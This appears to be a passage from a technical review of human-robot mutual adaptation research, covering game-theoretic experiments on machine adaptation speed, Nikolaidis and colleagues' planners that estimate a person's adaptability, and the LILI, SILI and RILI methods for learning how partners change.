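### Changing the machine changes where people end up

Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments with this game, each with 20 different people recruited online. Participants moved a cursor from side to side to set h, and a bar on the screen showed their current cost. They were told only to keep the bar as small as possible, and they could not see the machine's action. The researchers reversed the cursor's direction at random between trials so that people could not simply remember a good position.

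In the first experiment, the machine moved its action part of the way towards its best response about 60 times a second:

m ← m + α(h − m)

Each person completed 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each of seven values of α. At α = 0, the machine stayed at −0.2. At α = 0.003, it took nearly four seconds to cover half the distance to a new cursor position, and at α = 0.3 it took about a thirtieth of a second. At α = 1, it matched the cursor at once.

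As the machine became faster, people's actions shifted from the Nash equilibrium to the outcome in which the person leads. At the slowest setting, their actions did not differ significantly from the Nash prediction (P = 0.20) but were far from the prediction for a person who leads. At the fastest setting, they did not differ significantly from the prediction for a person who leads (P = 0.49) but were far from Nash. People did better with the faster machine, and in theory the machine did no worse.

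Simple trial and error explains the shift. Suppose a person moves the cursor slightly, looks at the bar and keeps the change if the bar shrinks. If the machine adapts slowly, the bar shows the effect of the move with m almost fixed. If the machine adapts quickly, the bar already reflects its response, so the person learns the benefit of leading without knowing that the machine exists. Chasnov and colleagues reproduced the shift by simulating a person who makes these comparisons and adjusts more slowly than the machine.

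They also note that speed would not have mattered if people had followed the gradient of their own cost with m held fixed, because two such learners come to rest at the same points whatever their learning rates. A robot designer who models the person as an ordinary gradient learner would therefore miss the effect of speed.

At the two extreme settings, however, the machine followed a fixed policy, either staying at −0.2 or always matching the cursor. Only the person was adapting, so the clearest statistical results concern one-way adaptation. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence about the settings in between. It reports similar games in which one or both players controlled two numbers instead of one, with 30 people for each version. When both players controlled two numbers, people ended near the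 Nash equilibrium at α = 0.001, near the equilibrium in which the person leads at α = 0.1, and about halfway between the two at α = 0.01, and the machine was still adjusting gradually at all three settings.

Isa and colleagues also changed what people could see. The first group saw a circle that grew with their current cost. A second group of 30 saw a small map of the costs around the cursor, calculated as if the machine would stay where it was. The second group's actions still shifted as the machine became faster, but they were generally closer to the Nash equilibrium than the first group's. The map was accurate at each moment, but it led people towards the outcome that was worse for them because it left out the machine's response.

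In Chasnov and colleagues' second experiment, the machine learned how people reacted to it. It used the rule m = Lh plus a constant, starting with L = 1. After each pair of trials that differed only in the constant, it estimated the person's response to a change in m by comparing their actions in the two trials. It then replaced L with the best response to that estimate. If people respond optimally, L should rise from 1 to 1.17, then 1.26, and eventually settle at about 1.35, the value for mutual anticipation.

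After ten such updates, the slopes of the person's and the machine's policies did not differ significantly from this prediction. Their actions had moved in the predicted direction but were still significantly short of the predicted values. The shift improved the person's outcome and worsened the machine's, so a machine that learns more about its partner does not always do better.

In the third experiment, the machine used what it learned to lower its own cost. It tried two slightly different values of L in each pair of trials, saw which gave it the lower cost, and moved L in that direction. If the person responds as well as possible to m = Lh, their action is

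h = (22L − 10) / (35L² − 50L + 75)

This is 0 at L = 5/11, where m is also 0 and the machine's cost is lowest. The machine can find this value of L by repeatedly changing L in whichever direction lowers its own cost, without estimating the person's cost.

People's actions moved from near 0.2 towards 0, and the machine's final cost did not differ significantly from its minimum. The final actions did not differ significantly from the machine's optimum, but the result for the person's action was close to significance (P = 0.07), and the final value of L did differ from 5/11. This is good evidence that the machine steered people most of the way and weaker evidence that it reached its exact target. In other experiments, the method worked from a different starting policy, for several optima and with costs that were not quadratic.

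According to the formulas, the steered person's cost is 0.096, higher than the 0.080 they would have if they led but lower than the 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium. Whether the machine has harmed them therefore depends on which of those two outcomes is the baseline. The participants could not make either comparison because they saw only the bar.

Pairs also seem to settle in physical tasks. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes ten people doing a tracking task with a controller that estimated their goals and adapted its help. When people took an active part, the controller's estimate of how much they cared about position levelled off within about 15 seconds. The researchers call the resulting strategies "apparent Nash equilibria" because the label depends on their model of the person. The result shows that mutual adaptation can be stable,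 but not that the person was playing a Nash strategy rather than leading.

Carrying a table differs from these games in two ways. First, small changes in h always altered the bar a little in the games, so people could find a better position by gradual adjustment. Gradual adjustment doesn't help between way A and way B, because every disagreement earns 0. Second, Chasnov and colleagues gave the person and the machine different goals. If both had the same bowl-shaped cost, the two equilibria would coincide at its lowest point, and the machine's speed would affect only how soon the pair reached it.

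How fast the robot adapts still matters with the table, because a person who does not know about the sensor acts on different payoffs from the robot's. If the robot follows every move at once, such a person will probably lead it to B. Adapting slowly gives the person time to discover A, but the robot earns nothing while the two disagree.

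## How can a robot plan around a person who adapts?

How long a robot should hold out in a disagreement over the table depends on how likely its partner is to adapt. The robot can plan for this if it has a rule for how people adapt and a way to estimate how readily a new partner will. *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, by Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, provided both, and Nikolaidis and colleagues later tested them in further experiments.

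### A person who switches between modes

The rule is the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model, which assumes that a person always follows one of a few modes. A mode is a complete way of doing the task and covers both partners' actions, so the table task has one mode for way A and one for way B. The person also works out which mode the robot is following. If the two modes differ, then at the next step:

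P(person adopts the robot's mode) = α

P(person keeps their own mode) = 1 − α

The number α is the person's adaptability. Someone with α = 1 switches after one disagreement, and someone with α = 0 never does. The model allows a small probability that the person's action fits neither mode. When that happens, the robot leaves its estimate of α unchanged.

The researchers assume that the person has a "bounded memory" and considers only the last k steps. They take the idea from Herbert Simon, who argued that people often lack the time and mental capacity for perfectly rational decisions. Each partner's mode is the one they followed most often in those k steps. If k = 3 and the robot has pushed towards A, A and then B, the person still takes the robot's goal to be A.

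Suppose the robot knows α, the person starts with B and remembers one step, and the pair have five tables to carry. Complying earns 30. If the robot insists on A, the pair lose the first round, and they lose each later round only if the person has still not switched:

Expected reward = 10 × [5 − (1 − (1 − α)⁵) / α]

The fraction is the expected number of lost rounds. At α = 0.3, the pair lose about 2.8 rounds and earn about 22. At α = 0.7, they lose about 1.4 and earn about 36. Insisting earns more than complying only if α is above about 0.48. In the earlier example with 20 rounds, the threshold was about 0.11, because a longer job leaves more time to benefit from a switch.

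The robot's behaviour depends on the payoffs as well as on the person. Nikolaidis and colleagues note that if A is worth far more than B and the penalty for disagreement is small, the robot insists on A whoever its partner is. If the penalty is very large, the robot always gives in. The person's adaptability, α, affects what the robot does only between these extremes.

### Estimating α while carrying the table

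A robot does not know a new partner's α, so the planner treats the task as a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a kind of POMDP that separates the visible parts of the state from the hidden ones. The robot sees the angle of the table and the modes both partners have recently followed, and it keeps a probability for each of five possible values of α. Because only α is hidden, the robot needs beliefs about one number rather than about the whole state, which makes planning much faster. The table task has 734 visible states, each paired with five values of α, for a total of 3,670 states.

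The robot updates these probabilities after each of the person's actions, using the same calculation that Ghose and colleagues' robot uses to infer a person's goal. It learns nothing from the first disagreement, because the person has not yet seen what the robot is trying to do. It does learn from the person's next choice, as the following calculation shows for a person with a one-step memory.

| | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Average α |
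|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| **Person keeps to B once** | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Person keeps to B twice** | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.17 |
| **Person switches to A at once** | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The robot could push for A in the first two rounds and give in if the person is still choosing B in the second. With six tables to carry, there is an even chance that the person switches to A for the second round, in which case the pair earn 50. Otherwise, the last four rounds earn about 23 rather than 24, because the person sometimes moves to A just as the robot gives up on it. The average is about 36.7, slightly more than the 36 from complying throughout. With five tables, the same plan earns about 28.4 and complying earns 30. A robot that knows nothing about its partner should therefore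 test them if it has six tables to carry, but not if it has five.

The real planner makes the same trade-off, but it also discounts rewards that come later. The SARSOP program computes an approximately optimal policy in advance. With a simulated person with α = 0, the robot gave in after two steps. With α = 0.75, it kept pushing for A for several steps, and the person switched to A.

In these tasks, the robot tests the person at the start. Nikolaidis and colleagues note that this need not be the case in a job with several stages. If disagreement does little harm in one stage but much more in the next, the robot might oppose a person who is already doing the right thing, to learn how they react before the next stage begins.

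### How much memory to assume

A short memory keeps the planning problem small, but it can make the robot misread people. In a pilot study with 30 people and a memory length of k = 1, the robot and the person kept switching at the same time in 23% of cases, like two pedestrians who step aside in the same direction.

Suppose the robot pushes for A and the person holds to B. The robot gives in and switches to B just as the person switches to A. The person then goes back to B. A robot that assumes a one-step memory sees only that the person has adopted the mode it just followed, so it concludes that the person is adaptable and insists on A again. A robot that assumes a three-step memory (k = 3) also considers that the person had mostly been choosing B, so it interprets the return to B as stubbornness and complies.

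The researchers used k = 3 for the main experiment. The number of states grows exponentially with k, and a longer memory would also have made the robot slower to notice a real change.

### Does insisting work on people?

The first experiment was online and used data from 69 people. Participants clicked buttons to turn the table. If the robot chose the same direction, they watched a video of the table turning. Otherwise, they read a message about the disagreement. The researchers started the table slightly turned towards B to encourage a preference for it, and they excluded anyone who still preferred A.

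One group worked with the planning robot, and a second with a robot that always pushed for A. A third used cross-training, the role-swapping method described earlier, in which the robot learns the person's preferences. In the final trial, 57% of the people with the planning robot switched to A, compared with 26% of those who cross-trained (p = 0.036).

Everyone with the stubborn robot ended at A, because the task could not finish any other way, so the stubborn robot did best if only the route matters. The argument against it is that people agreed more strongly that the planning robot was trustworthy (p = 0.048), although their satisfaction with the team did not differ significantly. The evidence on trust is thin, since it comes from one questionnaire item about a task that took a few minutes of clicking. The comments also favoured the planning robot. A fifth of the people with the stubborn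 robot criticised it, some of them calling it badly designed, while 26% of those with the planning robot remarked that it adapted to them.

Participants rated the planning robot no worse than the cross-trained robot on trustworthiness, its actions and the quality of the collaboration, within a margin of half a point on a five-point scale. The planner therefore moved more people to A without an obvious loss of goodwill. But no group worked with a robot that simply insisted for two or three steps and then gave in. Such a robot might have done as well, so the experiment does not show how much the estimate of α contributed.

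### Giving in teaches people to hold out

Nikolaidis and colleagues expected that people who refused to switch would come to trust a robot that gave way to them, and that this trust would make them more willing to switch later. They tested this with 43 people who carried the table four times. After the second trial, the researchers reset the robot's belief, so it began by insisting again.

Half of the prediction held. People who initially trusted the robot more, and those who were less confident in themselves, were more likely to switch in the first two trials. Among people who did not switch, trust in the robot rose significantly, but this did not change what they did. Overall, 47% followed the robot's way in the first part and 53% in the second, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.52). Everyone who had switched stayed with A, and only 13% of those who had not switched did so later.

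The refusers had also become more confident in their own ability to do the task. When they held out, the robot gave way and the table went through the door, so they had good reason to hold out again.

Another experiment showed that this lesson can carry over to a different task. A person and a robot had to pass each other in a hallway, and the robot tried to take the side the person had chosen. When 65 people did only the hallway task, 48% gave way. The researchers then had 58 people carry the table before crossing the hallway. Of those who had refused to switch with the table, 79% also refused in the hallway, while only 50% of those who had switched gave way.

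Earlier behaviour was a significant predictor (p = 0.028), but it explained only about 12% of the variation. Some people who held out said they had seen the robot give in during the table task and expected it to do so again. Others applied a rule from outside the task, and 29% of those who had switched with the table but not in the hallway said they were on the correct side because people should walk on the right.

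These answers fit poorly with a model that treats α as a fixed trait. If people hold out because they expect the robot to yield, α depends on what they have learned from the robot's behavior. In the carrying game, if the robot gives in on the third table, the person's α may be lower on the fourth. The researchers suggest that people become less adaptable as they come to believe the robot is more adaptable, but they did not test this.

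*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) describes a planner that accounts for how a person adapts to the robot. The robot tracks the person's strategy, which can change quickly, and their belief about the robot, which changes slowly and carries over between episodes. The simulated people in its tests become cautious when they are unsure what the robot will do, and aggressive when it has been predictable for a while. The robot's model of these people is simpler than the one used to simulate them, so it has to infer their sudden shifts without knowing what triggers them.

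### When only the robot can move things

If a person and a robot try to move a table in different directions, the table stays where it is, so disagreement itself prevents progress. When a person steers a robotic arm with a joystick, only the robot's actions move the arm, so a robot rewarded only for reaching the better goal would ignore the joystick. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) therefore subtracts a penalty from the robot's reward at each step in which it appears to be pursuing a different goal from the person's.

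The person's goal is also harder to infer. If two bottles are on a table and the person pushes the joystick forward, they could be heading for either. The robot has to estimate the person's goal and α together. The person is also guessing the robot's goal, so their chance of switching is α multiplied by the probability they assign to the robot heading for the other bottle. If α is 0.8 and the arm moves straight ahead, which fits both bottles equally well, the chance of a switch is only 0.4. A clear movement towards the other bottle raises that chance.

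The researchers set the rewards at 11 for the better bottle and 10 for the other, with a penalty of 0.32 for each step of disagreement. Ignoring discounting, the penalties for three such steps total 0.96, slightly less than the extra point for the better bottle, while four total 1.28. The robot therefore gains from insisting on the better bottle only if the disagreement lasts no more than three steps.

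The result depends heavily on this penalty. Nikolaidis and colleagues repeated the task with simulated people and different penalties. With any penalty smaller than 0.32, the robot ignored the person and always went for the better bottle. At 0.45 or more, it followed nearly everyone. Its behaviour depended on the person's adaptability only within a narrow range, and the value used in the experiment was at the edge of it. A designer would have trouble finding such a value for a new task without testing.

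In the experiment, 51 people each used a real robot arm to clear two bottles from a table three times. Each person chose which bottle to pick up first, and the researchers then defined the other one as better. With the planning robot, 9 of 16 people switched to the other bottle in the final trial, and 12 did so at least once. With a robot that only assisted them, 2 of 17 ever switched. Since the groups differed in the robot's behaviour, this is good evidence that the robot caused the switches.

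People trusted the planning robot more than one that always went for the "better" bottle (p = 0.010). Trust in the planning robot did not differ significantly from trust in the robot that assisted people. However, the researchers told the groups with the planning and assisting robots that the robot had a mind of its own and might not follow their inputs. They report no such warning for the group whose robot always went for the "better" bottle, which could explain some of that group's lower trust.

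### Asking instead of pushing

All these robots try to change people's minds through their actions, but Nikolaidis and colleagues also let the table-carrying robot speak. In the extended model, a person switches with probability α after a disagreement over the table and with a separate probability c, called their compliance, after a spoken command. The robot estimates both probabilities and chooses between pushing and talking.

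The researchers recruited 151 people online to compare three versions of the robot. With the silent robot, 60% switched to A. When the robot could say "Let's rotate the table clockwise", everyone switched, and trust stayed about the same. When it could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", 79% switched, which was not significantly more than with the silent robot, and the researchers could not show that trust was maintained. Some participants did not believe the claim, which they had no way to check. In a follow-up that dropped "I think", 90% switched, but the difference was again not significant, and people still doubted the robot.

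A direct request therefore worked better than planned pushing. But factories are often too noisy for speech, and someone has to write a phrase for each action. The robot also never gave its actual reason, which was that its sensor needs to face the door. The researchers suggest trying such an explanation in future work.

### When people change their own part

In the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model, adapting means adopting the robot's way of doing the task. But people often adapt in subtler ways, without copying the robot. For example, if a robot knocks over a bin whenever it reaches for a bottle, its partner moves the bin.

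Nikolaidis and colleagues model this with the repeated game introduced earlier, in which the person has probability α of learning the true payoffs of the robot's action. In each round the robot picks an action, which is a row of the payoff table, and the person then chooses the action that seems best in that row. They remember the rows they have learned, but learning one row teaches them nothing about the others.

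In one task, a person puts cups in a blue bin while the robot puts bottles in a red one. The reward is the number of objects in the bins at the end. The person doesn't know that the robot may knock the blue bin off the table when it reaches for the closest bottle, or that the robot can't lift the farther bottle while there is water in it.

| | Person clears cups | Also moves the bin | Also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
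|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot does nothing** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Robot picks up the closest bottle** | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Robot picks up both bottles** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first the person clears only cups, since they know of no reason to do more. The robot could play safe and earn 2 a round. It could go for the closest bottle, lose the cups once and probably earn 3 a round from then on. It could also try for both bottles, fail completely in the first round and probably earn 4 in each later round.

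With α = 0.9 and three rounds, a robot that tries for both bottles every time earns 0 in the first round. The person has learned by the second round with probability 0.9 and by the third with probability 0.99, so the expected total is 0 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 7.56. Reaching for the closest bottle every time earns 1 + 2.8 + 2.98 = 6.78, and doing nothing earns 6. The best plan is therefore to try for both bottles from the start, even though the robot knows the first attempt will fail.

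This plan is worthwhile only if there are enough rounds and the person learns quickly. With only two rounds, trying for both bottles would earn 3.6, less than the 4 from doing nothing. With three rounds, trying for both is the best plan only if α is above about 0.63. Below that, the robot should leave the bottles alone.

If the robot can tell after each round whether the person has learned, it can find the best plan quickly. Once the person has learned a row (one of the robot's actions) that the best plan reveals, the robot should provably keep playing that row until the end. If a row is worth revealing even though doing so lowers the reward at first, the robot should reveal it early, while enough rounds remain to benefit. The computing time then grows in proportion to the number of rows times the number of rounds. When the robot cannot tell, each row can be untried, possibly learned or certainly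 learned, which gives 27 states for three rows and 59,049 for ten.

### What goes wrong if the robot expects too much

If the robot assumes that people learn the whole payoff table from any one of its attempts, it has no reason to fail with both bottles. It can reach for the closest bottle first, which loses less reward, and expect the person to work out that the other bottle needs emptying. The table below compares this plan with the others, again with α = 0.9.

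| Plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both bottles every time** | 0 | 3.60 | 3.96 | 7.56 |
| **Closest bottle every time** | 1 | 2.80 | 2.98 | 6.78 |
| **Nothing every time** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6.00 |
| **Closest, then both twice: what the robot expects** | 1 | 3.60 | 3.96 | 8.56 |
| **Closest, then both twice: if people learn only the row played** | 1 | 0 | 3.60 | 4.60 |

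The robot expects a reward of 8.56 but gets 4.60. In the first round it teaches the person about the bin but not the bottle, so the heavily penalized failure still happens, one round later. The robot would have earned more by assuming that people never learn and doing nothing.

*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) proves that the best policy that allows for changes in a person's goals does at least as well as the best policy that ignores them. For example, a busy person might always make scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. If a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, the person may have time for an omelette, and a robot prepared only for scrambled eggs will be less useful. The theorem assumes that the robot correctly accounts for how people change, so it is consistent with the poor performance of the table-clearing robot, which planned for change but had the wrong idea of how people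 learn.

The experiment with 60 people on a university campus supports this account. Each person cleared the table three times with a robot that assumed either partial or complete learning. In two of the four groups, the experimenter also asked people after each round what they would do if the robot repeated its action, and entered into the program whether they had learned. The robot that assumed partial learning earned 42% more than the one that assumed complete learning when neither had this information, and 52% more when both had it. The effect of the learning assumption was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

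Asking people whether they had learned made no significant difference, perhaps because a robot that assumes partial learning can usually guess the answer. In the model, knowing the answer raises that robot's expected total only from 7.56 to 7.60.

The model predicts a larger advantage than the researchers found, about 64% rather than 42%. One reason is that some people did better than the model allows. In the group whose robot wrongly assumed complete learning and received no answers, four of ten people emptied the bottle in the second round, although they had not yet seen the robot fail to lift it. Two of them said they did it because they had time.

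Other people learned more slowly than the model assumed. After the robot had failed with both bottles, 73% of participants emptied the bottle in the next round, not the assumed 90%. By the third round, all of them did. The overestimate did no harm here, because trying for both bottles is still the best plan at α = 0.73, earning about 6.6. But even 73% may be high for ordinary use, because after each failure the experimenter told participants that the robot's motors had exceeded their limits and explained how force and distance affect the motors. People might learn less from a robot that failed without explanation, or might think it was broken.

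In simulations with 1,000 random payoff tables for each game length, the robot that assumed partial learning generally did better. The gap narrowed in long games, where people eventually learn the payoffs whatever the robot assumes.

### Where these planners stop

Someone has to list the modes in advance. This is easy for a table with two ways out or a hallway with two sides. When the modes are less obvious, Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest grouping recorded demonstrations into types or computing the equilibria of the game. A person could still do something that isn't on the list, such as tipping the table on its edge, and the planner would treat it as noise even if it worked better than any listed mode.

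The experiments were also short, with two to four trials per person, and most of the table and hallway data came from people clicking on videos. The researchers expect more complicated adaptation when people reflect on a long history or on each other's beliefs, as in poker. A person who carries furniture with the same robot for months has such a long history with it.

More recent planners relax some of these assumptions. *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (2025) uses a measure of stubbornness, which changes during the task, to decide when the robot should stop leading and start following. *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (2025) instead has the robot adapt to the person by default and give feedback only when the person has blocked progress beyond a set threshold. This makes less use of the robot's information but does less damage if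 the robot is wrong about the best way to do the task.

The Nikolaidis planners have no such protection, because they treat the robot's payoffs as correct. The experiments do not test that assumption. In the arm study, the better bottle was whichever one the person had not chosen. In the table study, the researchers excluded everyone who agreed with the robot from the start. The results show that a robot can move people away from their first choice, but they do not show whether it should.

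Finally, these robots plan but do not learn in the usual sense of reinforcement learning. The designer supplies the payoffs and the rule by which people change, and the robot estimates only the missing parts, such as the value of α or which rows the person knows. It can therefore work with a stranger after two or three steps, while a Q-learner would need far more rounds than anyone would tolerate. But the robot cannot find out if the rule is wrong. When people in the hallway held out because the robot had given in before, it could record a low α but could not discover that its own behaviour was the cause. To do that, it would have to learn from its interactions how people change.

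## Can a robot learn how a person adapts from experience alone?

In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020), a robot learns to predict how its partner's plan will change from one interaction to the next, using only its own record of states, actions and rewards. It needs no hand-written rule for how people change, no list of modes and no adaptability parameter. A later version of the method has worked with people, but learning from scratch took thousands of interactions. A robot that first practises in simulation needs fewer, but it then depends on the simulated partners its designer invents.

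### A hidden strategy that changes between interactions

The method represents the partner's current plan by a short list of numbers, z, called the latent strategy. In the carrying game, each table is one interaction, and z could represent whether the person intends to use way A or way B. The person keeps the same strategy for the whole interaction. The robot cannot observe z, but its transitions and rewards depend on it:

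T(s′ | s, a, z) and R(s, z)

For example, a robot that pushes towards A finds that the table doesn't move if the person intends B. A robot that knew z would face an ordinary Markov decision process. Because it doesn't, the problem is a hidden-parameter Markov decision process. In the version that *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013) defines, the hidden parameters stay fixed for the whole task, which makes them easier to infer. Xie and colleagues keep z fixed within an interaction but let it change afterwards:

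z(i+1) ~ f( · | z(i), τ(i) )

Here i numbers the interactions, and τ(i) is the robot's experience (its states, actions and rewards) in interaction i. The strategy dynamics f is the rule by which the person's strategy changes. Because τ(i) includes the robot's actions, f can describe the copier from earlier, who adopts whatever the robot chose last time. It can also describe someone who alternates between A and B whatever the robot does. In the carrying game, f can describe a person who switches to the robot's way with probability α, but the robot now has to discover that rule itself.

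### Learning a strategy that nobody labels

The algorithm, LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), trains three parts together:

1. An encoder takes the robot's experience from the last interaction and predicts z for the next one.
2. A decoder takes this z, together with the robot's states and actions in the next interaction, and predicts the new states and rewards that followed.
3. A policy takes the current state and the predicted z and chooses an action.

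The robot stores each interaction and trains on pairs of consecutive ones, without ever finding out the person's actual strategy. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until z contains enough information to reconstruct what happened next.

Suppose the robot plays the carrying game with the copier. Choosing A earns 10 if the robot also chose A in the previous round, and 0 if it chose B. The encoder has to output different values of z in these two cases so that the decoder can predict both rewards. The values have no fixed meaning and could be 1 and −1, or 0.3 and 7, as long as the decoder turns them into the right rewards.

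The encoder does not need the previous z as an input, because the robot's experience usually reveals it. If the robot chose A and earned nothing, the person must have chosen B.

### Why influence emerges without an instruction

Xie and colleagues train the policy to maximise its reward over all interactions, with later ones discounted:

Σ γⁱ · E[ Σ R(sₜ, z(i)) ]

The inner sum runs over the steps of one interaction and the outer sum over the interactions. The formula has no term that rewards the robot for influencing its partner. But the robot's actions in one interaction affect the partner's next strategy, and some strategies let the robot earn more reward than others.

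When the person is the copier, a robot that maximises only the current reward predicts the person's initial B, chooses B and earns 6 every round. It predicts perfectly but never finds anything better. A robot that also counts later rewards leads the person to A if γ is above 0.6, because it gives up 6 in the first round to gain 4 more in each later round. If A and B were worth the same, it would have no reason to lead the person to A.

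Xie and colleagues compared LILI with a version that maximised the reward of each interaction separately. In one simulation, the robot chased a target it could not see around a circle. The target moved a step clockwise if the robot finished an interaction inside the circle, and a step counterclockwise if it finished outside. The version that maximised each reward separately reached the target accurately but followed it to distant parts of the circle. LILI learned to stop just short of the target or just beyond it, which kept the target moving back and forth near the robot's starting point. LILI was less accurate in individual interactions but earned more reward overall. In the other simulations, where every strategy was equally good for the robot, the two versions performed the same.

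In another experiment, two robot arms played air hockey. The striker always aimed away from where the defender had last blocked. LILI blocked 91% of the last 100 shots, compared with 44% for the same reinforcement learning algorithm without a latent strategy. Blocks on the left earned twice the reward. Since the striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row, at most about half its shots could go left. Against LILI, 41% did, while against the short-sighted version the striker spread its shots evenly over three directions.

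The evidence from people at this stage was limited to one expert, who aimed by the same rule as the robot striker and took 40 shots at each of two trained robots. The robot without a latent strategy blocked 18, and the short-sighted version of LILI blocked 29. Xie and colleagues did not use full LILI because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when a person's shots were imperfect. The test suggests that the method can predict a person who follows a known rule, but it does not show that the robot can influence one.

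LILI also did worse with partners that had longer memories. When the target in the circle task responded to the last 11 interactions instead of only the last one, LILI's average reward fell from −0.7 to −4.5, close to the −5.2 of a robot without a latent strategy.

### Preferring a partner who stays the same

Learning how a partner moves between many strategies takes a lot of data. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, propose that the robot should instead get its partner to settle on one strategy, then learn the best response to it. Their algorithm, SILI (Stable Influencing of Latent Intent), adds a reward for stability:

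R_total = (1 − β) · R_task + β · R_stable

In the version that worked best, R_stable is −1 if the partner's predicted strategy has changed since the last interaction and 0 otherwise. The weight β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 1, the robot would get the same reward from a person who always chose B as from one who always chose A. Smaller weights do little harm with the copier, because moving the person to A incurs only one penalty. With γ = 0.9 and one reward per round, the move is worthwhile for any β below about 0.97. More generally, Wang and colleagues note that seeking stability should not reduce the long-run task reward if the robot can keep the partner in the strategy that is best for the robot.

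A stability reward can help a robot persist with a behavior that at first lowers its task reward. In one simulation, a speaker told the robot which landmark to visit, using a code that changed at random unless the robot passed close to the speaker. SILI learned to make this detour by about interaction 250, and the code then stayed the same. LILI found the detour around interaction 1,250 but abandoned it because its task reward had dropped. All of these experiments used simulated partners. Real people may have good reasons to vary what they do, such as resting a sore back.

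### Partners who follow different rules

LILI and SILI both learn a single f, which assumes that everyone responds to the robot in the same way. Suppose half of the robot's partners are copiers and half alternate between A and B. After a round in which the robot and its partner both chose A, a copier chooses A again and an alternator chooses B. An encoder whose only input is the last round cannot distinguish them. The robot's best option is A, which earns 10 with a copier and 0 with an alternator.

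Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, allow for many rules:

z(i+1) = f_p( z(i), τ(i) )

The subscript p stands for the rule this partner is following. The robot does not know p or when it changes. The conference paper *RILI* (2022) introduced an algorithm, also called RILI (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent), that uses a second encoder to estimate p from the partner's last four strategies. In the example, the sequence B, A, B, A suggests that the partner is alternating, so the robot can choose B in the next round. The policy also accounts for the uncertainty in these estimates, so when the robot is unsure, it can choose an action that does reasonably well with several kinds of partner.

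| | LILI | SILI | RILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How partners change** | One rule for everyone | One rule for everyone | Many rules, and a partner can switch between them |
| **What the robot maximises** | Task reward over many interactions | Task reward plus a reward for stability | Task reward over many interactions |
| **People in the original study** | One expert, with the short-sighted version | None | 22 in a game of tag, 11 building towers |

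In one simulation, the partner's rule had about a 1% chance of changing after each interaction, so the robot met roughly 300 rules in 30,000 interactions. RILI did nearly as well as a robot that could observe the partner's strategy. LILI and SILI did no better than a robot that always moved to the middle of the circle. When Parekh and Losey stopped RILI's learning and brought back its first five partners, it still coordinated well with them. RILI's rewards fell when the chance of a rule change was 20%, because recent behaviour then predicts the partner's next action less reliably.

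### What RILI's guarantee covers

Parekh and Losey also give a bound on how well a trained robot will do with new partners. It comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which relates a learner's average error on examples it has seen to its expected error on new ones. With probability at least 1 − δ,

C_new ≤ C_seen + √[ (KL + ln(2√N / δ)) / 2N ]

Cost is the negative of reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. C_seen is the robot's average cost over the N rules it has encountered, and C_new is its expected cost over all the rules it might encounter. KL measures how far the robot's learned estimates of z and p have moved from the distribution it started with.

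The bound assumes that new partners come from the same distribution as the old ones and that the robot has stopped learning. It therefore offers no guarantee for a robot that trains with simulated partners and then works with people, unless the simulated partners follow the same mix of rules as people. It also covers only the average, so the robot could still do badly with a particular person.

The bound is loose for small groups of partners. With δ = 0.05 and N = 40, the second term is at least 0.26, even if KL is zero. Lowering that minimum to 0.06 takes about 1,000 partners. The derivation is also partly an analogy, since KL covers the estimates of z and p but not the network weights, which the same partners helped to train. Parekh and Losey checked the bound in simulation with robots trained on 10 to 40 rules, and the cost with 1,000 further rules stayed below it each time.

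### Playing tag with people

In the first RILI study, 22 people played tag on a computer. They chose where to hide on a circle, and a virtual robot that could not see them tried to reach them. The robot started with no training and kept learning from one participant to the next, for 15,000 rounds with each algorithm. A catch meant finishing within half a radius of the person, and RILI caught people 37% more often than LILI.

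RILI also affected where people hid. The robot started each round in the upper half of the circle, so it earned more when people hid there. Over the last 1,000 rounds, people hid there significantly more often with RILI than with LILI (p < 0.001), although the robot's reward depended only on its distance from the person.

This is some evidence that influence can emerge with real people, but it comes from only a few participants. Each person played about 680 rounds with each algorithm on average, so the last 1,000 rounds probably came from only two or three people. Each algorithm was also trained only once, and the significance tests appear to treat rounds, rather than people, as independent samples. A second run with different people might have produced a larger or smaller difference.

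To get more varied behaviour, the researchers also limited how far people could move between rounds. In early trials, everyone had jumped to the point opposite the robot.

Tag is a competitive game, so influencing the person means leading them to a worse hiding place. A partner in the carrying game, who wants the robot to succeed, may be easier to predict than someone trying to escape, and may change their behaviour to help the robot learn. But the tag study tested only the robot's ability to catch someone who is running away, which is a different skill from helping a partner find a better way to work.

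### Building towers after practice in simulation

The second study used a real robot arm. In each round, a person chose one of five coloured blocks, and the robot tried to choose the same colour without seeing the person's choice. Before working with people, the robot practised for 10,000 rounds with three kinds of simulated partner. One chose the block farthest from the robot's last choice, another copied the robot, and the third worked through the blocks in order.

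Eleven people then played 30 rounds with each algorithm. RILI matched the person's block more often than LILI did for 10 of the 11 people. If the algorithms were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur only about 1% of the time. LILI chose the middle block in 87% of rounds, although people chose it in only 34%. The middle block is the safe choice for a robot that cannot predict its partner, because it is never far from the right one.

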